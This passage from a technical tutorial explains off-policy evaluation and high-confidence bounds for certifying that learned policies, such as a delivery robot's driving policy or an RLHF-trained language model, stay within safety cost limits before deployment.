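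The more direct solution is to create overlap before collecting the log. Recommendation services often show some items at random for this purpose. The delivery company could let its robots choose at random between actions that its engineers consider about equally safe, such as passing a bench on the left or the right. It could then evaluate policies that change how often the robots take each of these actions, but not policies that introduce new ones.

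### Fitted Q-evaluation

A different approach is to learn a cost predictor from the log. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q-evaluation for this purpose and used it to check cost limits. Q(s, a) stands for the expected cost from now on if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the target policy afterwards. For a target policy that picks one action π(s) in each state, the procedure is as follows:

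1. Start with an arbitrary predictor, Q₀.
2. For each logged step, take the state s, the action a, the cost c and the next state s′, and compute y = c + γQ₀(s′, π(s′)). The factor γ is at most 1 and gives later costs less weight.
3. Fit a new predictor, Q₁, that predicts y from s and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, using the newest predictor each time.
5. Average the final predictions over the logged starting states, using the target policy's first action in each.

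Suppose a robot squeezed past a bench without touching anything and ended up beside a pedestrian. If the current predictor estimates the expected future cost there at 0.03, and γ is 1, then y for the squeeze is 0 + 0.03. Each round of fitting carries information about contacts back one more decision, to the choices that led to them.

There are no weights to multiply, and the company doesn't need to know the incumbent's probabilities. The method produces a number even when the incumbent is deterministic, which is also its main danger. If no logged robot ever overtook a pushchair at full speed, the predictor still returns a cost for doing so, extrapolated from whatever the regression treats as similar, and the company can't tell from the number alone that it is a guess.

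The mathematical guarantee of Le and colleagues requires the log to cover the states and actions that the target policy would reach, and the type of predictor to be flexible enough to represent the costs it must fit in each round. They acknowledge that the error from an unsuitable predictor can't be estimated in general. Jiang and Li raise the same problem with regression methods and warn that each assumption made during evaluation reduces the credibility of the result.

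Le and colleagues tested the method in simulation, where they could check the answers. In one task, an agent crossed an 8-by-8 grid of ice and incurred a cost of 1 if it fell into a hole. They set the limit at 0.1, about 75% of the behaviour policy's cost, and logged 5,000 episodes. The policy their algorithm learned from this log stayed within the limit in testing. In a car-racing task with about 1,500 logged episodes, fitted Q-evaluation was clearly more accurate than three methods that use importance weights. In both tasks the behaviour policy took some random actions, so the logs had variety that a rule-based controller's log would lack.

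### The doubly robust combination

The doubly robust estimator starts from a cost predictor and uses importance weights only to correct it. For a single decision it is

> estimate = Ĉ(s, π) + w × (c − Ĉ(s, a))

where Ĉ(s, a) is the predicted cost of the logged action and Ĉ(s, π) is the average prediction over the actions that the target policy would choose.

Suppose the predictor gives the correct contact rate for waiting at the busy crossing, 1%, but gives 3% for going when the true rate is 4%. The prediction for the target policy is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2%, which is half a percentage point too low. In the log, the contact rate for going is one percentage point higher than predicted. Decisions to go make up 20% of the logged decisions there and have a weight of 2.5, so the correction is 0.2 × 2.5 × 1 = 0.5 percentage points. Adding this to the prediction gives the correct rate, 2.5%.

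Jiang and Li extended this formula from single decisions to sequences by applying it at every step, working backwards from the end of the episode. If the company knows the incumbent's probabilities and there is overlap, the estimate is unbiased even with a poor predictor. A good predictor leaves only small errors to correct, so large weights add less noise. If the company has to estimate the probabilities too, the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows, provided either the weights or the predictor is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If both are wrong, the estimate can remain wrong however large the log is.

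The method also can't remove all the randomness. Jiang and Li proved that, without extra assumptions about the environment, the variance of any unbiased estimator has a minimum that depends on the squares of the importance weights. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect predictor can match that minimum but not beat it. The company can use the predictor to estimate how often pedestrians step sideways on average, but not which of the 13 trips with the largest weights will happen to include one who does.

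The company also has to keep some trips out of training. If it trains the policy and estimates the policy's cost on the same trips, the estimate may reflect lucky coincidences that the policy learned to exploit. Splitting the log in half leaves only about 100 of the 200 contact trips for evaluation.

### Effective sample size

To see whether a few trips dominate, analysts often calculate the effective sample size:

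> ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n, the number of logged trips, if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if a single trip has nearly all the weight. It is roughly the number of trips under the target policy that would be as informative as the weighted log. For the policies in the table above, with ratios of 1.2 and 0.2, it is about 6 trips out of 10,000.

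A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an importance-sampling estimate, but a high one is weaker evidence of accuracy than people often assume. Dutta, Liu and Tang argue this in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, a paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe the usual formula for effective sample size as an approximation designed for self-normalised importance sampling. It uses only the weights and does not account for how much the rewards or costs vary. With an effective sample size of 100 trips, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a contact rate of 50% and about 1 point for a rate of 1%, so even the smaller error is as large as a safety limit of 1%.

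The formula also doesn't indicate how accurate other methods are. For example, fitted Q-evaluation can be very accurate when the effective sample is tiny and badly wrong when it is large. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, which can be compared across methods, and using simulations to check how often those intervals contain the true value.

The effective sample size can also be higher when the most relevant trips are missing from the log. In the delivery example, most logs of 10,000 trips would contain no trip with a weight of 9,100, and without one the formula would typically give about 15 instead of 6. The result is even more misleading with the deterministic incumbent. Every trip has the same weight, 0.13, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000, although the log contains nothing about what happens when the target policy departs from the rules.

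A training algorithm can also exploit the measure. Volkers and colleagues tried to make their ventilator policies easier to evaluate by rewarding a large effective sample size during training. The effective sample size was almost at its maximum on the training patients, but only about 10% of the maximum on new patients. In one episode, the policy gave the clinician's first choice a probability of 0.04, although clinicians made that choice with an estimated probability of 0.71. It then gave most of the clinician's later choices nearly twice the probability that clinicians did, which brought the episode's weight back to an ordinary 3.3. Directly penalising differences between the learned policy and the clinicians' policy carried over better to new patients.

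*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) still supports using the measure for the more modest purpose of ranking estimates by risk in advance.

### How the methods compare when the answer is known

The largest comparison among these sources is *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Voloshin, Le and colleagues tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to a racing video game. For each test, they generated a log with one policy, used it to estimate the value of another, and then ran the second policy 10,000 times to find its true value.

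No method was consistently best. The leader, a hybrid called MAGIC that blends importance weights with fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10% of the best result for a given test in 30.0% of cases. Fitted Q-evaluation alone came second with 23.7%, and did particularly well when data were scarce. In the racing game, which had very long episodes, none of the regression-based methods convincingly beat averaging the rewards in the log, which amounts to assuming that the new policy is as good as the old one.

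The difference between the two policies affected the accuracy of the estimates at least as much as episode length did. When episodes were short and the policies were similar, lengthening the episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. This suggests that the delivery company may benefit more from keeping the new policy close to the incumbent than from splitting trips into shorter stretches.

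Choosing among the methods is hard because each has settings that need tuning, and an analyst with only a log can't tell which setting brings the estimate closer to the truth. The test data were also easier to work with than most real logs, because Voloshin and colleagues made every behaviour policy random enough to guarantee overlap, and no unrecorded information influenced its actions.

### Evidence from hospitals

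Medical records have neither of these advantages. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They learned a policy for giving fluids and blood-pressure drugs from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients, with a decision every four hours, and kept 3,855 patients for testing.

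On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy would have chosen, so the rest had a weight of zero. Those 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for patients in general, because a shorter stay leaves fewer chances for the treatment to differ from the policy's choice. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

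A self-normalised estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. Its estimate for that policy counted only patients whom doctors had left untreated because they were less ill. A model fitted to the records overestimated the learned policy's value so much that it implied no deaths, although 21% of the patients in the data had died. The doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the doctors' decisions, but it relied on the same model.

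Larger datasets have not solved the problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied the choice of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. Each record had only two decision points, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six treatment options. Even with such short episodes, the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was about 9.8 × 10¹⁴. A weight can become very large even with a single decision if the behaviour policy's estimated probability of the treatment given is close to zero.

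Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. The reward was based mainly on a disability score three months after the stroke. By this measure, the learned policy was better than the doctors by 0.0069, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the apparent improvement to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That result also passed a standard check for unrecorded influences.

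Both figures depended heavily on how ill the patients had been on arrival. Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively, and those patients also have worse outcomes. Severity therefore affects both treatment and outcome, which statisticians call confounding. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's later disability from information recorded before treatment, then used the difference between the actual and predicted scores as the reward. This reduced the improvement from 0.0069 to 0.0033. With the deterioration penalty included and corrected in the same way, the improvement was 0.0025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.007. The same kind of correction reduced an apparent improvement of 0.0133 in disability after one year to −0.0004.

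The correction may have removed some real benefit, up to about 27% by Rhee's estimate. Even so, the remaining gain would be less than 3% of the smallest difference that clinicians consider important. The result comes from one registry, whose hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, so a policy had little room to improve on them. Rhee also works for a medical AI company. But the study shows that an improvement found in a large sample with a small p-value can mostly disappear once patients' initial condition is taken out of the reward.

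The delivery company could make a similar mistake. If the incumbent slows down in crowds, where contacts are more common, then slow driving will appear to cause contacts unless the log records crowding. Without that record, an estimate would make a faster policy look safer. A camera that measures crowding would fix this error, but no statistical test can establish that the log includes every such factor. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) accepts that the assumption that it does is untestable, and suggests explaining estimates through typical cases that an expert can inspect. An engineer who sees that the trips with the most weight in the estimate all took place on empty streets will know not to trust the result in the town centre.

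### What an estimate can do for a limit

Logged data are better suited to comparing policies than to measuring any one of them, because an error that affects all the candidates equally does not change their order. Rhee cites a study by Tang and Wiens in which the ranking from fitted Q-evaluation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, while rankings based on the Q-values that a learning algorithm produces for its own use had a correlation below 0.3. In Rhee's roughly 450 training runs, those Q-values also overstated the improvement by a factor of 5 to 131 relative to fitted Q-evaluation. But rankings can fail too when the candidates overlap with the log to different degrees, as in the case of the untreated sepsis patients.

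The company can also use an estimate to rule out a bad candidate, provided that the candidate stays close to the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent does randomise, and the new policy differs from it at only five of the 50 decisions in a trip, with the same probabilities as before, 0.8 and 0.96. The largest possible weight falls from 9,100 to 2.5, and the effective sample size rises from about 6 trips to about 4,800. If the estimated contact rate is then 4%, the statistical error is roughly 0.6 percentage points either way. The company can reject this policy without putting anyone on the pavement at risk. Gottesman and colleagues likewise advise researchers to evaluate policies that don't differ much from what doctors already do.

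Approving a policy is harder than rejecting one, and sometimes the log can't show that a policy meets the limit. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) studies how much data it takes to certify that, for example, at most 1% of requests to an online service exceed a cost budget. In the family of problems it analyses, the amount of data needed is proportional to the largest importance weight and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the true rate and the limit. A policy twice as close to the limit therefore needs four times the data.

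With 10,000 trips and a confidence parameter of 5%, the company can't use their upper confidence bound to certify a limit of 1% once the largest possible weight exceeds about 12, even if no logged trip had a contact. If the largest possible weight is 9,100, the company would need nearly 8 million trips. Another method might need fewer, but the company has no prospect of making up a shortfall that large by waiting for its log to grow.

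The amount of data needed also depends on what the company stores. Bourigault and Bourigault show that a log containing only the weighted records of acceptable outcomes omits which action led to each failure. In their worst-case examples, a 1% limit then requires on the order of 100 times as much data. If the company also stores the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each candidate, it can recover the stronger test without collecting new outcomes.

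They also stress that an inconclusive result does not mean the policy is unsafe. The learned delivery policy might have a contact rate of 0.5% and still fail to qualify because it rarely takes the actions the incumbent took. To find out whether the policy is safe, the company would have to gather trips in which its robots take the new actions. It could instead train a policy that stays closer to the incumbent's actions.

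## How does a conservative bound decide whether to deploy?

An estimated contact rate of 0.8% doesn't show that a policy meets a limit of 1%, because the estimate may be too low by chance. To allow for this, a designer can calculate an upper confidence bound, U, which the true cost exceeds with probability at most δ, and compare it with the limit:

> if U ≤ d, deploy the learned policy; otherwise, keep the incumbent

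The rule therefore has at most a δ chance of deploying a policy whose true cost is above d, but it does not limit the chance of rejecting a good one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes intervals calculated from logged data as a natural "deployment gate". A narrow interval centred above the incumbent's performance supports deployment, while a wide one means the data don't justify a confident claim.

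### Four bounds on the same 1,000 trips

Suppose the delivery company's learned policy has driven 1,000 supervised trips, 20 of which included a contact, and the limit is 3%. The observed rate is 2%, and the estimate needs no importance weights because the policy itself produced the data.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. If every cost lies between 0 and b, and n is the number of trips, then

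> U = average cost + b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With b = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and U is 5.9%, so the company keeps the incumbent. The margin would be the same if the observed rate were 50%, because the formula doesn't depend on how much the costs vary.

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance, V:

> U = average cost + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

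Here V is about 0.02, and U falls to 4.1%. The range b matters less than in Hoeffding's bound because the formula divides it by roughly n instead of √n, but it still dominates in small samples. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a paper on learning policies from recorded data, uses 100 evaluation episodes. At that sample size, the last term alone adds almost 9% of the largest possible cost, even if every observed cost is zero.

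Student's t-test treats the average as if it followed a normal distribution:

> U = average cost + t × √( V / n )

For δ = 0.05 and a large sample, t is about 1.65, which gives a U of 2.7%. The bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with repeated resampling. A computer draws 1,000 trips at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and records their average cost. After doing this about 2,000 times, it takes the 95th percentile of those averages, which is about 2.8%.

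| Method | U after 1,000 trips | Trips needed for U to reach 3%, if the observed rate stays at 2% | Main assumption besides independent trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 5.9% | 15,000 | The range of costs is known |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4.1% | 2,900 | The range of costs is known |
| Student's t | 2.7% | 530 | The average is roughly normally distributed |
| Bootstrap | 2.8% | 600 | The sample resembles future trips |

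The company would deploy if it used the t-test or the bootstrap, and refuse if it used Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein. Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein keep the error rate at or below 5% at any sample size. The t-test and the bootstrap do so only approximately, and the approximation is worst for rare harms. If a policy's true contact rate is 0.2% and the limit is 0.1%, there is a 13.5% chance that 1,000 trips include no contact. The average and the variance are then both zero, so the t-test gives a U of zero. The bootstrap does too, because it can only resample trips without contact. The policy then passes, which makes the real error rate nearly three times the intended 5%.

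### Clipping heavy-tailed weights

The bounds get much looser when the company has only the incumbent's log and has to use importance weights. If weighted costs can reach 50, b is 50, and Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 trips grows from 3.9 to 194 percentage points. The resulting 95% upper bound on the contact rate is 196%, which is useless because the rate can't exceed 100%. The last term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone adds 43 percentage points.

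Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way around the range. They worked with rewards that are never negative and looked for a lower bound. Their method replaces every weighted reward X that exceeds a chosen level c with c itself. This clipping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the true one. When the same c applies to every episode, the bound is

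> L = average of min(X, c) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V is now the variance of the clipped values. The largest possible weight no longer appears. If c is too high, the last term is large, and if c is too low, clipping removes too much of the reward. The method uses one twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, the guarantee requires a clipping level that doesn't depend on the data used for the bound.

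Thomas and colleagues tried this on 100,000 simulated runs of mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true average reward had to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion.

| Method | 95% lower bound on average reward |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
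| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Clipped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The delivery company has to turn its cost into a reward before clipping, because clipping the weighted costs would make the policy look safer than it is. It scores a trip 1 if there is no contact and 0 if there is. If L is the lower bound on the share of contact-free trips, then 1 − L is an upper bound on the contact rate. The conversion makes the estimate noisier, because the weights of about 9,800 contact-free trips now affect it as well as those of the 200 trips with contact.

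In return, the company gets protection against missing data. With the deterministic incumbent of the previous section, the basic estimate of the contact rate was a misleadingly low 0.26%, because it counted every departure from the incumbent's rules as harmless. If the company instead estimates the share of contact-free trips, those departures add nothing to the estimate, which is only about 13%. The lower bound on that share is lower still, so the upper bound on the contact rate is above 87% and the company keeps the incumbent. Thomas and colleagues prove that, in general, their lower bound remains valid when the log lacks some of the new policy's actions.

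The second test, on online advertising, simulated visitors using data from a Fortune 50 company's website. Each visitor could see up to 20 advertisements. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. Two million simulated visitors were enough to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, though the lower bound on its clicks per visitor was only 0.077. With five million visitors, the bound rose to 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect two million records in a week or so, far more than a delivery company with 10,000 trips could.

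### Bounds that need less data

Researchers have since tried to get useful bounds from smaller logs by accepting weaker guarantees. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) combines the bootstrap with a model of the environment learned from the log. Its first method fits a new model to each resampled log and simulates the target policy in that model. Its second method uses a model to reduce the noise in an importance-weighted estimate. In two simulated tasks, both methods generally produced tighter bounds from less data than bootstrapping importance-weighted returns alone.

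The first method can give a wrong bound if its model is bad. When Hanna and colleagues deliberately fitted the wrong type of equation, the bound settled at too pessimistic a value, and more data could not correct it. An error in the other direction would have made the bound unsafe. They recommend importance sampling with concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein, when safety must be strictly guaranteed.

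The second method has a less obvious weakness. When there are few episodes, its self-normalised weights pull the estimate towards the incumbent's performance. Hanna and colleagues consider this harmless when the only question is whether the new policy beats the incumbent, but it matters when the new policy must stay within a separate limit. If the incumbent's contact rate is 2%, the limit is 3% and the new policy's true rate is 4%, an estimate pulled towards 2% could lead to the new policy being approved.

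Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, avoided multiplying weights over an episode. Their method has three steps:

1. It estimates how much more often the target policy would encounter each situation and action than the log does. These ratios must be consistent with each other, because a policy can only act in the situations that its earlier actions lead to.
2. It considers every way of giving some logged steps slightly more importance and others slightly less. The chosen confidence level determines how large these changes can be.
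3. It takes the lowest and highest policy values that such changes can produce as the two ends of the confidence interval.

This method doesn't require the incumbent's action probabilities, so it suits companies that never recorded them. Dai and colleagues repeated most of their tests 200 times and found that the intervals were narrower than those of older methods and contained the true value about as often as intended. On Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task with only 25 logged episodes, the intervals contained the reference value too rarely, probably because the optimisation did not fully converge. The version they tested is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large log. They also proved a bound for finite logs but left it out of the experiments because it can be too conservative.

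### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

A company normally has many candidate policies, and testing them all on the same data weakens the guarantee. If it tests two bad policies with δ = 0.05 each, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. A training algorithm may compare thousands of policies before choosing one.

The solution in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, is to keep most of the data out of the search:

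1. Put one fifth of the episodes in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate. For each policy, predict what its lower bound on the test set would be, and pick the policy with the best estimated performance among those likely to pass.
3. Calculate the candidate's actual bound on the test set, once.
4. If the bound meets the required performance, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

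The delivery company would choose its policy using 2,000 trips and test it on 8,000, because testing a policy usually takes more data than choosing one.

With a small training set, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent by luck and then fails the test. To prevent this, the algorithm can restrict itself to mixtures of the incumbent and a new policy. In the earlier example, the probability of the usual action is 0.8 under the incumbent and 0.96 under the new policy, so moving a tenth of the way toward the new policy gives 0.816. The largest possible weight for a trip then falls from about 9,100 to 2.7, which makes a useful bound far more likely. The algorithm decides how far to move by trying different mixtures on parts of the training set.

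Thomas and colleagues set the required performance at the incumbent's estimated level and δ at 0.05. In mountain car, the strict clipped bound allowed an improvement after 900 episodes, or after 400 when the algorithm used mixtures. The bootstrap needed the least data, as few as 50 episodes in some experiments. They also simulated an advertising campaign using data from a Fortune 20 company, with up to 3,000 episodes, and the strict bound again needed the most data. The algorithm approved a policy worse than the required level in less than 0.6% of cases in mountain car and never in the advertising task.

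These advertising results aren't directly comparable with the earlier paper's figure of two million visitors, although they look far better. The data came from different companies, and the later algorithm could search for policies likely to pass, whereas the earlier test was applied to a single given policy.

Both advertising tests took place in simulators. In *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015) instead applied the bounds to a bank's records of about 200,000 website interactions. The bank had chosen offers at random in about 20,000 of them, and these supplied the data for validation and testing. Random choice gave the log the overlap that a rule-based system's log lacks. A hospital or a robot operator has far less freedom to randomise than a bank, where a wrong offer does little harm.

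### What happens when the test runs again and again

Moving a tenth of the way towards a better policy brings only part of the benefit, so the company will want to collect more data and move again. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes an algorithm for this. The paper originally stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ, however large k was. In a one-page correction, *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017), Thomas replaced 2δ with kδ, capped at 1.

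With δ = 0.05, the original bound on the error probability was 10% for any number of updates. The corrected bound, kδ, is 60% after 12 updates and reaches 100% after 20, where it no longer guarantees anything. Thomas notes that kδ may be too pessimistic. If the tests were independent, the figure for 12 updates would be 46%, but they share training data, and nobody had shown that the lower figure applied.

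A company that knows how often it will update can divide δ among the tests. For weekly updates over a year, a total error probability of 5% leaves about 0.1% for each test. This widens the margin only moderately, because δ enters Hoeffding's formula through a logarithm. With 1,000 fresh trips per test, the margin grows from 3.9 to 5.9 percentage points. *InvEvolve* (2026), a system that uses language models to write stock-ordering rules, similarly divides one total error probability among all its comparisons within each period.

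The test data must also be independent of the candidate policy. Thomas and colleagues preferred a version of their algorithm that keeps old test data, because larger test sets give tighter bounds. But the result of an earlier test influences which policy the algorithm proposes next, so the old data are no longer independent of the new candidate. They judged the error from this dependence to be small compared with how conservative the strict bound already is. Formally, though, this version's guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

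### Seldonian algorithms and "No Solution Found"

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turned this approach into a general framework. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

> Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is the policy or model that the algorithm produces from them, and g measures unwanted behaviour. Values of g above zero are unacceptable. For a cost limit d, g is the expected cost minus d. The probability covers the whole process of collecting data, training and testing, so the condition applies to the algorithm, not to any one policy.

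The framework also shifts work from the person applying an algorithm to its designer. Normally, the user has to find a penalty that produces acceptable behaviour. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user only defines the unwanted behaviour and chooses δ, and the designer has to ensure that the guarantee holds. For example, a doctor could specify that a new insulin policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common, without knowing how often any policy causes it.

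Thomas and colleagues tested this example in a detailed simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised such episodes. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never did, and it improved on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

When the evidence is insufficient, a Seldonian algorithm can return "No Solution Found" instead of its best guess. The mathematical guarantee covers this answer by assuming that whatever happens next is safe. Suppose the delivery company has set d at 1% and the test finds no solution. Its robots then continue under the incumbent policy, whose contact rate of 2% is twice the limit, even though the algorithm's guarantee still formally holds. The company therefore needs a safe fallback, which might mean making fewer deliveries or none.

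### High-confidence limits for language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, also trains a separate cost model on judgements of which response is more harmful. It tries to keep the average cost at or below zero, but does not test whether the finished model meets that limit.

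Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the language model on the others under a stricter condition than the limit itself:

> average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ d

K is larger when δ is small or when there are few prompts, and the method inflates it further because training compares many versions of the model. The finished model then answers the prompts that were set aside. If the t-test's upper bound on its average cost is at most d, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". The method needs no importance weights because the new model can answer stored prompts without any user seeing the result, so in this respect a language model is much easier to test than a delivery robot.

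In their main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. They ran the method 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, and it never returned an unsafe model. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 independent runs. Every candidate model also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

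In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model under progressively stricter limits, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. They did one run at each limit.

| Limit on average cost | Safe RLHF met the limit | HC-RLHF met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | Yes | Yes |
| −7 | Yes | Yes |
| −9 | No | Yes |
| −12 | No | Yes |

The extra caution did not make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4 model rated the HC-RLHF responses more helpful than the Safe RLHF responses in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

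The guarantee concerns the average score from a learned cost model, which can be low even when a few responses are very harmful. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a follow-up method called RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of just its mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still treats certifying safe deployment as an open research problem.

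### Does the test refuse too often?

A conservative test can do harm by keeping a worse system in place. If the learned delivery policy's true contact rate is 0.5%, every 10,000 trips under the incumbent include about 150 more trips with contact than they would under the learned policy. The company won't know the test made an error, because it never finds out how the rejected policy would have performed.

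Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.2 quadruples the permitted chance of error but only reduces Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 trips from 3.9 to 2.8 percentage points. The company gains more by keeping the candidate close to the incumbent, which shrinks the weights. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) presents a recommendation method that does this selectively, encouraging the new policy to imitate the old one where the old one's logged actions look promising. Bourigault and Bourigault found in their experiments that better records can also change the decision to deploy.

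*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that high-probability bounds are more conservative than guarantees that hold only on average, but protect better against the worst outcomes. That protection is worth more when a bad deployment is hard to reverse. An advertiser can withdraw a poor policy the same afternoon and lose only a few clicks, so a test that needs two million visitors may cost more than it saves. For an insulin policy, the added protection may justify some months of unnecessary delay. But if the incumbent policy is harming people, refusing to replace it isn't automatically cautious, and the company should consider the harm from both rejecting a good policy and deploying a bad one before it picks δ.

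### When the assumptions fail

The good published results for the t-test and the bootstrap do not support using a t-test on rare contacts. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* compared both methods with a strict bound on a skewed distribution with occasional very high values, using 100,000 trials for each sample size. The strict bound never failed, the bootstrap failed in about 5% of trials, as intended, and the t-test failed in 5% or fewer. But these were lower bounds on a quantity that is sometimes unusually high. A typical small sample of such a quantity misses the extreme values, so its average is too low. An underestimate is safe for a reward but dangerous for a cost such as contacts.

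*Hi-CoLA* (2026), a method for controlling buses with flexible routes, adds another layer of approximation by training a neural network to predict bounds from the 2015 clipping method. The network can mispredict a bound, so its output doesn't automatically have the same guarantee.

Every method, including the strict ones, assumes that future episodes will come from the same source as the logged ones. If the company collected its log in winter and deploys the policy in summer, when the pavements are crowded, a 95% bound calculated from the log isn't reliable for the new contact rate. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), acknowledge that trends and seasons often violate this assumption in marketing. Chittepu and colleagues give the same warning about language models, whose users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.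 A safety test on 4,000 ordinary prompts can't bound the harm from prompts that people write to defeat it.

Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate bounds by arguing that, if conditions are changing anyway, treating an average as normally distributed may be a minor error by comparison. This is a fair argument for the t-test when there are thousands of episodes and no extreme weights, but it doesn't justify trusting either bound after conditions have changed. A designer who expects change therefore has to keep measuring costs after deployment.

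### The limit is an input

Even a perfect bound shows only that the cost is probably below d. If the company had copied the benchmark convention and set a limit of 20%, a policy with contact in 15% of trips could pass with 95% confidence. With a smaller δ and enough data, it could pass with 99.9% confidence, but the limit would still be wrong.

The language-model experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a limit is strict. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, so adding 5 to every score would leave all its predicted preferences unchanged. A limit of zero therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Banerjee, 2025) argues that cost models trained this way can label safe responses as unsafe, and replaces them with a classifier that judges each response on its own. With a classifier, people can check what the limit means, but someone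 still has to decide which responses are harmful and how many to allow.

Limits based on the incumbent have a more ordinary problem, which is estimation error. Thomas and colleagues set the required level to an estimate of the incumbent's performance. If the delivery company's log happens to show a contact rate of 2.3% when the true rate is 2%, the test will accept policies slightly worse than the current one.

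The cost may also leave out the harm that matters. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues say their framework does not deal with unwanted behaviour the user never considered. If the learned policy avoids contact by stopping on dropped kerbs, where it blocks wheelchair users, every such trip has a cost of zero and makes the policy look safer.

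## How many labelled outcomes does a limit need?

Suppose the delivery company runs its learned policy under supervision, and someone records whether each trip included a contact. The company can then calculate an exact bound on the contact rate from a count, without importance weights. It must still assume that trips are independent and that future trips will resemble the recorded ones.

### Counting violations

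The standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. If n trips include k contacts, the upper bound U is the rate that satisfies

> Pr( k or fewer contacts in n trips, if the true rate is U ) = δ

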